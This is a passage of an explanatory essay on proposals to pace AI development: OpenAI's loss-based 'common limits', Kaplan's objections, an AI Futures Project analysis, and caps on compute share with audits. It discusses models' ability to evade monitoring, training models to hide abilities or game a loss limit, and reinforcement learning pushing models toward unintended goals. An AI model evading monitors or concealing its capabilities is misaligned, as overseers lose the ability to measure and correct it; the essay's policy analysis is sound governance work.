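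A backlog seems the better default explanation, because it accounts for both the long flat stretch in the loss and the fall that followed. It doesn't rule out that AI systems also sped up the research, but the two explanations lead to different predictions. A company can use up a backlog only once, so if the backlog was the cause, the slope should flatten over the next few models.

The flat stretch may also be partly an artefact of measurement. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), loss hardly changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. OpenAI switched to a different tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. If the new tokeniser splits code into fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, which makes the later losses look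 worse than they should. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve comes from the measurement. The post expresses doubt about this but notes that OpenAI admits to using a small test set.

Changes in training text are another possible cause. Because of this problem, Patel and Han (2026) avoided using loss as a measure in their experiment with old and new data. OpenAI tests on code, so a model trained on a larger share of code should do better on that test even if it has improved little elsewhere. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as a dull choice that still yields gains.

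### The proposed common limits

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and to commit not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The post quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) gives one example of a milestone, a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI staff replied to early criticism that the proposal was not yet a specific rule. The proposal doesn't specify a number for the limits or who would enforce them.

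Better algorithms would not make a loss limit outdated, as they do a FLOP threshold. If they let a developer reach a loss of 0.70 with a tenth of the compute, the limit still applies. A METR researcher quoted on Don't Worry About the Vase considers loss a better basis for limits than compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

But nobody knows which abilities a model will have at a given loss, so anyone setting a limit on loss wouldn't know what it would prevent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, observed that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. Pachocki writes that he doesn't know what will emerge between 0.68 and 0.7 either.

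Comparing companies is an easier problem. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's tokeniser produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one splits it into 30% more tokens. If the model with fewer tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token, the other has 0.90 / 1.3 = 0.69, which would put it inside Pachocki's window although it is no better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes most of the difference. Companies would also need a shared test set. Anthropic and OpenAI now each use their own data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

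### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan answered on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and naming three drawbacks of loss as a limit. The most important is that loss leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3 has almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 149 on Anthropic's capability index, 22 points higher. A falling limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5, which has a lower loss, but allowed o3, which is more capable. Kaplan argues that loss gives a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

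According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post, he also thinks developers could evade the limit with almost no downside by adjusting training so that the loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable. Companies usually want their test scores to look good, but a loss limit would give them a reason to make the loss look worse.

His remaining worry is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to make models pursue things their developers did not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks that score the model, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, a developer that stayed at the permitted loss for a year could then train the same base model with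 a third of the FLOP and spend the rest on reinforcement learning.

Kaplan proposes tracking four measures instead of setting a single limit: loss, a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would have outside auditors work inside the companies to check the figures. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise thinks that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

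### Why the limit might still help

Three members of the AI Futures Project analysed a simple version of the limit, in which companies train no model with a lower pretraining loss for at least a few months (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). They agree with much of the criticism but still support the limit.

They give an extreme example of gaming, a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but it assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z. Loss is the negative logarithm of probability, so a single Z in the test set makes the model's loss infinite. An auditor would notice that at once, and could retrain the model briefly to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Other cases are harder to judge. A company might have good reasons to train its models to predict several tokens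 at a time, or to change its tokeniser, and either could raise the measured loss. On LessWrong, Zach Stein-Perlman thinks it would be easy to worsen the loss while barely harming the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim concedes this for deliberate sabotage, but thinks most other plausible measures are easier to game.

Larsen and colleagues worry more that unused algorithmic progress would build up under the limit. Researchers would keep finding better algorithms that the company could not use to pretrain a stronger model. Competitors could steal these algorithms, and once the limit was lifted or broken, the company could return very quickly to near its old trend. At current rates, a year's freeze would build up a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, or a 15-fold gain in effective compute when growth in FLOP is included. They answer that the delay still gains time, and that the later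 surge makes things worse overall only if its harm outweighs the value of that time. They would much prefer a limit that also restricted research on pretraining algorithms.

Larsen and colleagues are less reassuring about reinforcement learning, because existing pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that outperforms human researchers. That AI could then build smarter systems without any further fall in loss. They treat this as a reason to add other limits later. Their case depends on companies adding those limits, and a company that had accepted a loss limit might argue that it had done enough. They consider that risk and judge that the value of a first shared standard outweighs it.

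### Capping the share of computing

The group's preferred alternative is to limit research instead of models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies cap the share of their compute used to improve capabilities. In its example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and serving customers takes up 51%.

Each company would log every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the person responsible, and the code and data involved. It would convert different chips to a common unit, such as H100 equivalents, and sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Work that helps both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as non-capabilities work. An outside auditor would check the result. Dean and Larsen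 think their basic method is too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could hold the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. They worry most about companies renting computing power elsewhere and mislabelling research.

Unlike a loss limit, a cap on the share of computing used for research covers reinforcement learning and slows the discovery of new algorithms, so less unused progress builds up. But a company could still speed up suddenly by switching its chips back to research overnight. If the share stayed fixed, research computing would also grow with the company's total. Cutting the share from 66% to 20% reduces research computing 3.3-fold, and a company whose total computing grew 4× a year, about as fast as Anthropic's spending, would make that up in ten months. After that, it would use more computing for research than before the cap, though still far less than it would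 without one.

The immediate slowdown would probably also be smaller than 3.3-fold. In the equation Tadepalli used to explain Anthropic's acceleration, a 3.3-fold cut slows software progress by a factor of 1.7 if research labour stays the same.

Anthropic has already moved partway towards this kind of disclosure. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing, and measures how much research AI performs and how well people oversee its agents. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators verify such figures, but the plan faces a difficulty that METR met in its October assessment, when Anthropic withheld evidence that could help competitors move faster. Shares of computing are less sensitive than that evidence, because they show how much research a company does but not what it found.
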